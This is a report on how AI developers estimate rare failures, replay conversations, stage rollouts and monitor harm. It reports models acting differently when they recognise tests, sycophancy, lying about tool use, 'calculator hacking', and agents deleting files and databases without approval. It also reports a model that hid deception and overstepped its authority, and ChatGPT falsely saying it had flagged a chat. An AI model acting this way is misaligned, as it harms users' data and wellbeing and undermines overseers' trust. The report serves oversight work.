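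The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in queries. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones is a millionfold increase, and nobody has checked whether the line stays straight that far. The forecasts also used test queries and later queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their wording when an attempt fails.

The wording of a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues used a separate model to reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to evade safeguards. Rewording one request about spreading xenophobia raised the chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful reply from about one in a million to 19%. A forecast based on one style of question could therefore miss most of the risk from another.

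### Making rare failures common

Drawing thousands of replies to every query takes a lot of computation. Angell and colleagues needed fewer replies because they altered the model's internal activity so that it misbehaved more often. They then corrected for the alteration with a standard technique called *importance sampling*. If a harmful reply is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original, it counts as one thousandth of a failure. The estimated failure rate is the average of these weighted counts. The estimates matched those from direct counting with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000.

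In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) start with two versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after. They measure how the training changed the probability of each next word, reverse that change, and then push further in the reverse direction until failures are common. They use these failures to estimate how quickly the failure rate falls as the model is moved back toward the safe version.

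In one of their tests, a model wrote code to compare two secret tokens and failed if the code's running time could leak information. Direct tests of 2,000 replies usually found no failures. With about 1,000 graded replies, their method could estimate rates as low as one in 100,000, and 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the reference values. An earlier method by Pernice and Aranguri, which also mixes a model with a less safe version, needed one-thirtieth as many replies as direct sampling.

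A rate of one in 100,000 is still a hundred times higher than one in ten million. These methods also need access to the model's weights or word probabilities, which outside testers of commercial chatbots usually lack. They measure how often a known failure occurs in a chosen situation, so the company still has to find out how often that situation arises.

### Replaying real conversations

Real conversations provide that missing information. OpenAI researchers first described tests based on them in December 2025. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) later compared the forecasts from such tests with what happened after release. They took recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Automated graders counted known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate audit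 looked for new ones. After release, the same graders examined real conversations with the new model.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. Across all the forecasts, the typical (median) error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The results for GPT-5.4 varied widely, as these six of the 20 categories show:

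| Failures per 100,000 replies | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The underestimate of emotional reliance failures is more worrying for safety. At a billion replies a day, the company would have expected about 106,000 of these failures daily but would have had 321,000.

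The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same. They were closer to the actual rate in 11 of 20 categories, but the main statistical test showed no advantage. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts were closer in 8. A company most needs to foresee large changes, though it can't know in advance which categories will have them.

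Companies also test new models on prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues examined 13 larger changes in the rate of prohibited content across three releases. Replaying ordinary conversations correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 cases, compared with 7 for the prompts that had caused misbehavior. These prompts are useful for checking whether an old failure has returned, but they are a poor guide to how often users will encounter it.

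The GPT-5.4 comparison was not a pure test of forecasting, because the researchers registered their first forecasts before release but improved the method and revised the forecasts afterward, before looking at the results. They later corrected two errors in the figures used for comparison. Most of the largest forecasting errors came from differences between the replay system and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because it is easier to make a replay more realistic than to predict what users will ask.

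Replay, too, can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI. At a billion messages a day, that could still mean almost 5,000 failures daily. The sample also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. If people choose temporary chats for sensitive subjects, the sample will contain too few of the conversations most relevant to some harms.

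### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. In tests designed to provoke scheming, GPT-5.2 mentioned being evaluated in its written reasoning 26.8% of the time, compared with 0.018% in real use. When asked to tell tests from real use, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of conversations from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed real conversations. Replaying real conversations therefore removes most of the clues that a model is being tested.

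This is harder with agents, because a replayed agent could actually delete files or send messages. For coding agents, OpenAI had another model simulate the results of each action. When the simulating model could see the original code, past results and read-only versions of network services, a judge based on GPT-5.4 mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. Without that access, the judge made this mistake 11.6% of the time.

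Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) replayed about 100,000 of these conversations, and their predictions for recent GPT-5 models were off by roughly a factor of three on average. But errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most connected to agents than in the others. WildChat is therefore useful for checking a company's claims about ordinary chat, but much less useful for checking claims about agents.

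### Long conversations and simulated users

OpenAI's replay includes long conversations, but the new model writes only one reply in each. If the new model flatters users slightly more, then after a hundred replies a user may be more isolated or more convinced of a false belief, and may write very different messages. The replay can't show this because the user was responding to the old model. The researchers found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns, but they describe those experiments as preliminary.

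Developers can test whole conversations before release by having another model play the user. Anthropic's tool Petri generates conversations of many turns to look for serious misbehaviour, such as deception or helping with misuse. Sheahan and Carroll compared Petri's published ranking of 11 models with their own ranking, which was based on replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. The two rankings agreed on which model was better in 53 of the 55 pairs.

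This is surprising, because about two thirds of the WildChat conversations contained at most two user messages. Ordinary chats may reveal the same weaknesses as long, hostile ones, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily. Sheahan and Carroll could not tell which was right. In either case, a ranking doesn't show how many real users will be harmed.

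Angell and colleagues propose combining a simulated user with importance sampling to estimate rare harms over many turns, but they have not tested it. Each conversation's weight is a product of one factor per reply, which could make the estimates unstable. If each of 20 harmful replies is twice as likely from the altered model as from the original, the conversation counts as about one millionth of a failure. The estimate may then depend on a few unusual conversations. Its accuracy also depends on whether the simulated user reacts as a real person would, and people in a crisis are hard to imitate.

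For agents, OpenAI advises that tests match the mix and length of real tasks. After incidents with a long-running model in internal use, it built new tests from those failures and found that improving the model's results on them also made the model safer in real use. Developers can build such tests only after the first failures have happened.

### Uses and harms that nobody tested

Even a perfect replay would contain only conversations from a few weeks or months ago, and usage may have changed since. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during a single model's release than between one model and the next, although updates to the system prompt may explain part of this. New features are even harder to test, because old conversations contain no requests that use them. Sidhu and colleagues list unexpected uses, new attacks and unforeseen model behaviour as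 reasons why failures that tests did not anticipate appear after release.

An open-ended audit can find some failures that nobody has named. OpenAI's audit of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but the researchers established this after the release, and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, they examined about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. Assuming that the audit would catch anything that appeared at least ten times, they could rule out new kinds that occur in more than about one in 35,000 replies. With a billion replies a day, a behaviour just below that threshold would still occur more than 28,000 times.

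The audit also looked only for misbehaviour visible in the conversation. A reply that seems harmless but leads a user to stop taking medication would pass, because the transcript doesn't show what the user did next. A grader can recognise flattery when instructed to look for it, but OpenAI had no dedicated test for it before its April 2025 update.

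## Releasing a change in stages and withdrawing it when it fails

When tests miss a fault in a new version of a model, the number of people it harms depends on how widely the company releases that version and how fast it can withdraw it. In a *staged rollout*, a company gives a change to a small share of users before giving it to everyone. In a *rollback*, it replaces a faulty version with an earlier one. OpenAI used both to some extent with its April 2025 update to GPT-4o. The updated model flattered users, a behavior researchers call *sycophancy*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explains what went wrong.

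### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May 2024 and updated it several times since. For each update, it tested many small adjustments separately and combined them into one model. Part of the training was *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes replies, a scoring system rates them, and the model is adjusted to make highly rated replies more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*, which measure things like whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe.

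For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the signal is often useful. But users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them to a better one that doesn't. The update also changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

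The combined model then went through the usual checks. Tests on prepared prompts generally looked good. The safety tests, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users and with high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and habits with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it.

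OpenAI has experienced staff talk to each new model before launch, and the only warning came from some of these testers, who said that this one "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but nobody had told the testers to look for it, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh their vague unease against good measurements. It launched the update because the users in the A/B test had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

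The A/B test was a poor check on this change because it partly repeated the training. OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, then used thumbs-up ratings to evaluate it. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would score well in both training and the test. Testing it on ten times as many users would have given the same misleading result with greater statistical confidence.

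Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was giving automated tests and A/B results more weight than the testers' doubts. That is hard to dispute in hindsight, but one case can't show how much weight such doubts deserve, because OpenAI did not report how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine.

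The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users soon posted examples of the new replies. One user, pretending to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it edited the system prompt, which it says quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday 28 April it began returning users to an earlier version. This took about 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults. ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users had the new model for two or three days before the prompt edit, and for about four days before the rollback finished.

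### The promise to block launches over behaviour

OpenAI promised to change how it approves updates:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would sometimes add an "alpha" phase for users who volunteer to try a model early.
- It would improve its prepared tests and A/B tests, and add tests for sycophancy.
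- It would check more carefully whether models follow its Model Spec, the public description of how they should behave.
- It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

The last promise is the easiest for outsiders to check. When OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's everyday models in August 2026, it published *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card describing the update's safety tests. In 2025, OpenAI had written system cards for big launches.

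The promise to block launches was tested a month later, when OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Jain said that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within its authority and one of reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

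Deception was on the 2025 list, so OpenAI did what it had promised. But this decision was easier than the one in April 2025, because GPT-6.1 failed measured tests, whereas the GPT-4o update passed them and only made some testers uneasy. It remains unclear whether a few testers' doubts would lead OpenAI to hold back a model that scored well and that users liked.

A capable agent can harm the company's own staff and systems before any customer uses it, so cancelling its release doesn't protect them. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an evaluation that a model must pass before employees may use it.

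### Grok's outdated instructions

In July 2025 Grok began posting antisemitic comments and praising Hitler on X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI's explanation that an update to code Grok depended on restored outdated instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. These instructions changed how the chatbot interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot. The company later removed the old instructions and reorganised the surrounding system.

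Other evidence complicates this account. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, found that xAI had already changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Musk said on 9 July that Grok had been too willing to do what users told it. According to Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler*, he wrote three days later that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but too much "garbage" came from the underlying model.

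All of these explanations may be partly true, but they call for different repairs. If the old instructions alone caused the posts, removing them is enough. If the model's weights already made such posts likely, another careless edit could bring them back.

xAI had tightened its controls only two months earlier, after the unauthorised edit that made Grok bring up "white genocide". It promised constant monitoring and measures to stop employees from changing the prompt without permission, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Those measures did not prevent the July failure, in which the instructions arrived with a code update. To catch that kind of fault, a company has to check the complete text that the model receives after every change to the surrounding software, and not only after someone edits the prompt.

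xAI disabled Grok on its own initiative, whereas governments stepped in over the chatbot's sexualised images the following winter. Disabling it stopped new posts but left the old ones online, and xAI had to remove those separately.

### GPT-5.6 and the deleted files

A rollback is least useful when a model can take actions. OpenAI gave trusted partners a limited preview of GPT-5.6 in late June 2026. It made the model generally available on 9 July, after the US government asked for a delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

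The next day the investor Matt Shumer reported that the most capable version, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home folder while he was using it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records that a secondary agent, launched to review a clean-up task, got the folder's location wrong and ran a command that deletes a folder and its contents. Three days later a software engineer, Bruno Lemos, reported that the same model had deleted his production database, the live data behind a working service.

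Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said that OpenAI had investigated "a handful of reports" of the deletions (quoted in Willison, 2026). He said they most often happened when users had given Codex full access to their computers and had switched off both the *sandbox*, which confines an agent to certain folders, and the automatic review of its actions. The model tried to point HOME, a setting that holds the location of the user's home folder, to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake.

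This matches Shumer's loss better than Lemos's, since a home folder is an unusual place for a live database. Sottiaux also said that such deletions were extremely rare but should not happen even in full-access mode, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. He did not give the total number of tasks, so nobody outside the company can calculate an incident rate from "a handful".

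OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published the same day as the model, reported that in simulated use before release, GPT-5.6 Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* describes one case in which a user had approved the removal of three named virtual machines. The agent could not find them, so it picked three others and deleted the work on them without asking. OpenAI advised users to supervise long coding jobs.

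In July, OpenAI released a model that overstepped its instructions more often than its predecessor did. In September, it held back another model, GPT-6.1, partly for the same reason. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse than the July model, or OpenAI may have raised its standard after the deletions. OpenAI's public statements do not show which explanation is correct.

OpenAI kept GPT-5.6 in service and added safeguards around it. According to *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI released a version of Codex on 16 July that recognised more forms of dangerous delete commands. It also steered users toward safer permission settings. OpenAI later told Codex not to reuse system settings such as HOME and gave the model further safety training, according to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*. When ChatGPT received new models on 6 August, Codex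 users still had the July versions.

That was defensible, because an older model might not have been much safer. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user of GPT-5.4 described losing 700 gigabytes after asking the agent to clear unnecessary files from one project. The problem isn't specific to OpenAI. According to HotHardware's *Claude AI Agent Confesses to Wiping a Company's Entire Database*, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to delete the database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. Rolling back a model doesn't restore the files it has deleted, and recovering them requires a backup that the agent cannot reach.

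### How large the first stage should be

Releasing a change to 1% of users reduces the daily harm a hundredfold, but it also reduces the evidence a hundredfold. Suppose a new version has a fault that would cause eight incidents a day if everyone used it, and that the incidents are independent:

| Share of users with the new version | Incidents per day | Average wait for the first incident | Chance of at least one in a week |
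|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.08 | 12.5 days | 43% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 30 hours | 99.6% |
| 100% | 8 | 3 hours | Effectively certain |

A faulty change is therefore more likely than not to run for a week at 1% without an incident. The company would have to wait more than five weeks for a 95% chance of at least one incident. If victims report only one incident in ten, the first report would take 125 days on average.

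Releasing a change in stages prevents harm mainly while the company is repairing a fault it has already recognised. Suppose the company needs three incidents to recognise the fault and three more days to remove it. With a full release, it recognises the fault after about nine hours, and another 24 incidents happen during the repair, for a total of 27. With a 1% release, it takes more than five weeks to recognise the fault, but the total is only slightly above three. In both cases three people are harmed before the company recognises the fault, so if it could remove faults instantly, staging would prevent almost no incidents in this example.

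Releasing in stages helps more when the company learns of incidents late. If each case took a month to reach the company, a full release would add about 240 incidents in that time, and a 1% release would add two or three. This matters for suicides, which the company may learn about only after a family reads the transcripts.

A small first stage works best for catching common faults. In the earlier example of a common-cause failure, a bad update made one conversation in 10,000 fail and caused 100,000 incidents in a day. Released to 1% of users, the same update would cause 1,000 a day, or about one every minute and a half. A company looking for the right sign would notice within the hour.

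A fault that makes an existing problem worse is harder to detect. Suppose the old version already causes eight incidents a day among all users and the new one would cause 16. After 30 days with 1% of users on the new version, the company should expect 4.8 incidents from that group, compared with 2.4 if nothing had changed. If it stops the rollout at five or more incidents, it will miss the doubling almost half the time and will also stop about one harmless update in ten.

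The company can avoid most of the conflict between safety and speed by gradually increasing the share of users who get the change. With a week at 1% of users and a week at 10%, the fault that causes eight incidents a day at full release would cause about six over the two weeks, instead of 112. The company would almost certainly have seen at least one by then.

Delay can also cause harm when the update is a repair. If the old version causes eight incidents a day and the new one would prevent them all, the same cautious schedule allows about 106 incidents that an immediate release would have avoided. A company should therefore release an urgent safety fix faster than a change to the model's personality. For the same reason, it makes sense that OpenAI edited the prompt quickly in April 2025 and then carried out a slower rollback.

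The choice of first users matters as much as their number. OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying customers to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It kept the model's strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. This is a good way to limit misuse, because the company knows who these users are, but it reveals little about how the model responds to lonely teenagers, since few of the first users are in that group. A random 1% of all users would include them in proportion, which volunteers for an alpha phase probably would not.

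Some harm, such as a growing dependence on a chatbot, also takes time to develop. A larger first group does not reveal it any sooner, so the stage has to last longer.

### Learning by releasing

Since tests and small stages miss rare faults, some developers argue that wide release itself makes models safer. OpenAI made a version of this argument in its account of the GPT-4o update, saying that no company can predict every problem and that real use shows what goes wrong and what matters to people when problems are subtle, such as changes in tone. It said it had learned how many people now asked ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen much less of a year earlier. xAI made a similar point during the Grok failure, crediting millions of users on X with helping it find and correct problems quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’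 Posts* (2025).

*Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, a review of users' complaints about an earlier version of Codex, traced the model's unexpected switching of languages mid-sentence to a bug that affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. OpenAI's replay tests also depend on earlier releases, because they use conversations people had with those models.

But the language bug was visible, harmless and easy to report. The more serious failures support the argument less. It did not take 500 million users to discover flattery. Anthropic had published research on it in 2022 and 2023, and OpenAI's staff had discussed it in connection with this model. User feedback, which is supposed to make models safer, also helped cause the flattery.

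Companies don't always prevent a known failure from recurring. OpenAI trained a coding model to avoid destroying data, as its *GPT-5.3-Codex* describes, but users still lost files to the later models GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6.

A company can learn from real use without releasing a change to everyone. When ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, releasing a change to 1% of them would have reached five million people. A fault that hit one user in a million each week would have affected about five of those people in the first week. A wider release would help the company find only faults that are rarer than that or that depend on many people using the model at once.

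This may be fair to users when rare faults do little damage, because users get a better product sooner and the company fixes the faults they report. It is unfair when rare faults can kill someone or destroy a business, because other people are protected only by what the company learns from harm to the first victims, most of whom never agreed to take part in a test.

### Models that nobody can recall

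A developer can't roll back a model whose weights it has published, because people run their downloaded copies on their own computers. They also choose the system prompt and the filters, and can retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed its open-weight model for the second time in four weeks to run more safety tests, because it could not retract the weights after release, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch*. A developer can still stage the release by offering the model only on its own servers for a few months and publishing the weights later. But it can't limit the weights to 1% of users, because any of them can pass the file on.

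When a model's weights are open, a bad update cannot reach everyone overnight, because each owner keeps the old version until they decide to replace it.

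## Detecting harm among hundreds of millions of users

A company can withdraw a faulty model or help a user in danger only after somebody notices the problem. ChatGPT handles at least 2.5 billion messages a day, far more than any staff could read, so OpenAI first uses software to look for harm.

### From live filters to human reviewers

AI companies search for harm in several layers, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. The fastest layer consists of *classifiers*, models that sort text into categories such as "threat of violence" and "harmless". They check messages and replies while the user waits, so they have little time for analysis. Slower classifiers, which can use more computation, then examine the conversations these flag. Other programs periodically search stored logs for failures that the live classifiers cannot detect. Human reviewers read some of the conversations that the software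 flags.

A filter that judges one message at a time can miss a danger that builds up over weeks. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that the signs can be subtle, spread across messages or hidden in ordinary conversation. It now uses "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognise risks that become clear only over time. So far, it uses them only for self-harm and harm to others.

OpenAI also uses language models as judges to review millions of conversations in several languages. When a judge finds a failure, it explains what went wrong, quotes the evidence and describes the apparent effect on the user. Users had complained in the chat about some of these failures. Others showed only in a change in the user's tone, and a few seemed to have gone unnoticed by the user. The judges are valuable because they can find these unnoticed failures, which no user would report, but the lack of complaints also makes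 the findings hard to check.

Monitoring software mostly detects the harms it was set up to look for. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The company got its first hints of that problem in March, from emails that users sent to its chief executive, Sam Altman.

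### Problems that people report first

Automated monitors miss many faults, even purely technical ones. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined Microsoft's records of faults in its generative AI services from June 2020 to February 2024. Engineers or customers reported 38.3% of the faults, and monitors caught the rest. For Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7%. False alarms were also more common for the AI services, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%.

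Part of the reason is that 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview. Many of the monitors were also adapted from tools for other kinds of cloud service. One of them raises an alarm if more than 4% of calls fail within an hour. This works well for detecting outages, but a harmful reply looks like a successful call, and a fault that harms one user in a million would never come near 4%.

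This study counts any fault in the service as an "incident", whether or not anyone came to harm, so the 38.3% does not estimate how often companies overlook injured users. Among the severe faults the researchers studied in detail, 49.8% degraded the service's performance, 35.7% were deployment failures, and only 14.5% produced invalid output. Users often found the invalid output first. For harmful replies, the share that people notice first could well be higher than 38.3%, because monitors have no simple measurement to track, such as response time.

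Users' complaints help only if they reach the company. Fortune (2025) describes how long conversations with ChatGPT left Allan Brooks shaken and worried that he had a mental disorder. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied the full chats and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks that it had flagged their conversation to OpenAI. A user who believes such a message has little reason to complain through a channel that works.

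Outside researchers can do this kind of work only when a user shares the conversations. They can then study one case more closely than the company did, but they cannot tell how many similar cases there are.

Doctors may also fail to connect a patient's illness to a chatbot. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation by the British newspaper The Observer, describes a 51-year-old sign-maker who stopped sleeping and began speaking manically after long conversations with Grok. His family took him to several emergency departments, and each time the staff sent him home. In April 2025 a psychiatric hospital detained him but let him keep his devices, and he kept writing to the chatbot. Nobody linked his illness to it until months later, when he did so himself after reading an article about the Human Line, a support group for people with similar experiences.

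The Human Line has collected 376 self-reported psychiatric emergencies involving chatbots from all the leading companies. The true number is probably much higher, because people have to recover well enough to report their own case, suspect the chatbot and hear of the group. But the chatbot may have played no part in some of the reported cases.

Evidence can also be scattered among several organisations. If a business builds a chatbot on another company's model, the business may receive the complaints while the model's developer holds the technical records. Sidhu and colleagues point out that no widely used system collects reports of near misses with AI, although other high-risk industries routinely collect them. A user who nearly acts on a dangerous answer but decides against it will usually leave no trace outside the chat.

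### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI can estimate *prevalence*, the share of users who show a given sign in a given period, by searching all the conversations it keeps. The table gives the estimates from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, and the table's numbers of people are calculated using exactly 800 million.

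| Sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some users show more than one of these signs, so the total is between 1.2 million and 3 million people a week. If 0.05% of 2.5 billion daily messages contain some sign of suicidal thoughts or intent, that would be 1.25 million messages a day.

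A weekly figure also leaves it very uncertain how many people are affected over a year. The total would be 1.2 million if the same people showed signs of suicidal planning every week, and about 62 million if they were different people each week. A company planning support for these users needs to know which is closer to the truth, because a person in a long crisis needs different help from a person who has one terrible night.

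To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each condition, had outside experts review its definitions, and used a detection system to find matching conversations. It has not disclosed how it defines or detects delusions associated with AI, according to the Pulitzer Center's article. Even the members of OpenAI's council of outside experts on well-being do not know how the company arrived at the figure for psychosis and mania.

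OpenAI called the results an initial analysis and warned that they "may change materially" as its methods improve and its users change, a warning it has since repeated. If the same shares held for the 1.2 billion weekly users of November 2026, about 840,000 people a week would show signs of psychosis or mania and 1.8 million would show signs of suicidal planning. These are rough guesses because both the audience and the product have changed since October 2025.

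### Why most alarms can be false

Finding the people behind such percentages is harder than it sounds, because nearly everyone is in the other group. Take a classifier that looks for the 0.15% of users with signs of suicidal planning. It catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. In a week with 800 million users:

- 1.2 million people show the signs, and the classifier flags 1.08 million of them.
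- 798.8 million people do not, and the classifier flags about 8 million of them.

The classifier therefore flags about 9 million people, of whom only 12% are true cases. It also misses 120,000 people who do show the signs. The share of true cases is low because users who don't show the signs outnumber those who do by more than 600 to one, so even a classifier that is right about 99% of them wrongly flags millions.

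The share of true cases that a classifier catches is its *recall*, and the share of its flags that are correct is its *precision*. If q is the prevalence, r the recall and f the share of other users whom it wrongly flags, then

precision = r q / [r q + f (1 − q)]

For rare dangers, precision depends mostly on f. The next table keeps recall at 90% and adds a hypothetical example in which one user in a million (800 people) is planning serious violence.

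| Other users wrongly flagged | Flagged for suicidal planning | Correct flags | Flagged for planning violence | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.1 million | 12% | 8 million | 0.009% |
| 0.1% | 1.9 million | 57% | 800,000 | 0.09% |
| 0.01% | 1.2 million | 93% | 81,000 | 0.9% |

A classifier that detects suicidal planning well can therefore be nearly useless by itself for finding attackers. Even if it wrongly flags only one ordinary user in 10,000, more than 99% of the people it flags for violence are not planning an attack. Many might be writing crime novels or asking about the news.

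A second check can make flagging much more accurate if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a slower classifier examines the 9 million users flagged for suicidal planning, again catching 90% of the true cases and wrongly keeping 1% of the others. About 1.05 million people remain flagged, and 92% of them are true cases. But the two checks together miss 228,000 true cases, while the first alone misses 120,000. If the second classifier instead repeats half of the first one's false alarms, about 4 million false alarms remain, and only one flagged user in five is a true case. Models often make the same mistakes, so a company should test the two classifiers together before relying on the 92% figure.

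False alarms also affect the prevalence estimates. In the example, the classifier flags 1.13% of all users, more than seven times the true share, so the company must subtract the false alarms it expects:

prevalence ≈ (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

Suppose the company believes that f is 1%. If f is really 1.1%, the formula gives a prevalence of 0.26% instead of the true 0.15%, or 2.1 million people instead of 1.2 million. If f is really 0.9%, the formula gives 0.04%, or 300,000 people. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in f can make the estimate about 75% too high or too low. OpenAI's detection system may be far more accurate than this one, but nobody outside the company can calculate the uncertainty around the 0.15% estimate without knowing the system's error rates.

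OpenAI acknowledges the problem, comparing it to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The company accepts some false alarms to catch enough of the true cases. The acceptable number depends on what happens to the people flagged. Showing a helpline number to someone who does not need it does little harm, so a classifier with 12% precision may be good enough for that, but it is not good enough for sending police to someone's home.

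### More cases than reviewers can read

Someone has to check the flags before the company takes any drastic step. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a very small team at OpenAI searches millions of ChatGPT messages for disturbing content and is falling behind. One person who did this work felt as if she were reading people's diaries for a living.

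This is unsurprising given the numbers in the example. If a reviewer needs five minutes per case, checking 9 million flagged users would take about 19,000 full-time staff. A good second classifier would leave 1.05 million cases, which would still take about 2,200 staff. Five minutes is also optimistic for a conversation with thousands of messages.

A review team that receives slightly more cases than it can check falls further behind every week. If it can check 100,000 cases a week and receives 110,000, after ten weeks it has a backlog of a full week's work. If the team reviews cases in order of arrival, it will by then read each one a week late, which is often too late to help someone who may be in immediate danger.

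The company can have reviewers take the most alarming cases first, but the less obvious ones may wait indefinitely, including some from dangerous users who write calmly. It can also have reviewers check a random sample of flagged and unflagged conversations. A sample of a few thousand is enough to show how often the classifier's flags are wrong. Estimating how many true cases it misses takes far more work, because fewer than one in 6,000 of the unflagged users in the example is a true case. Sampling improves the next version of the classifier but doesn't help most of the people flagged this week, so a company needs reviewers for both jobs.

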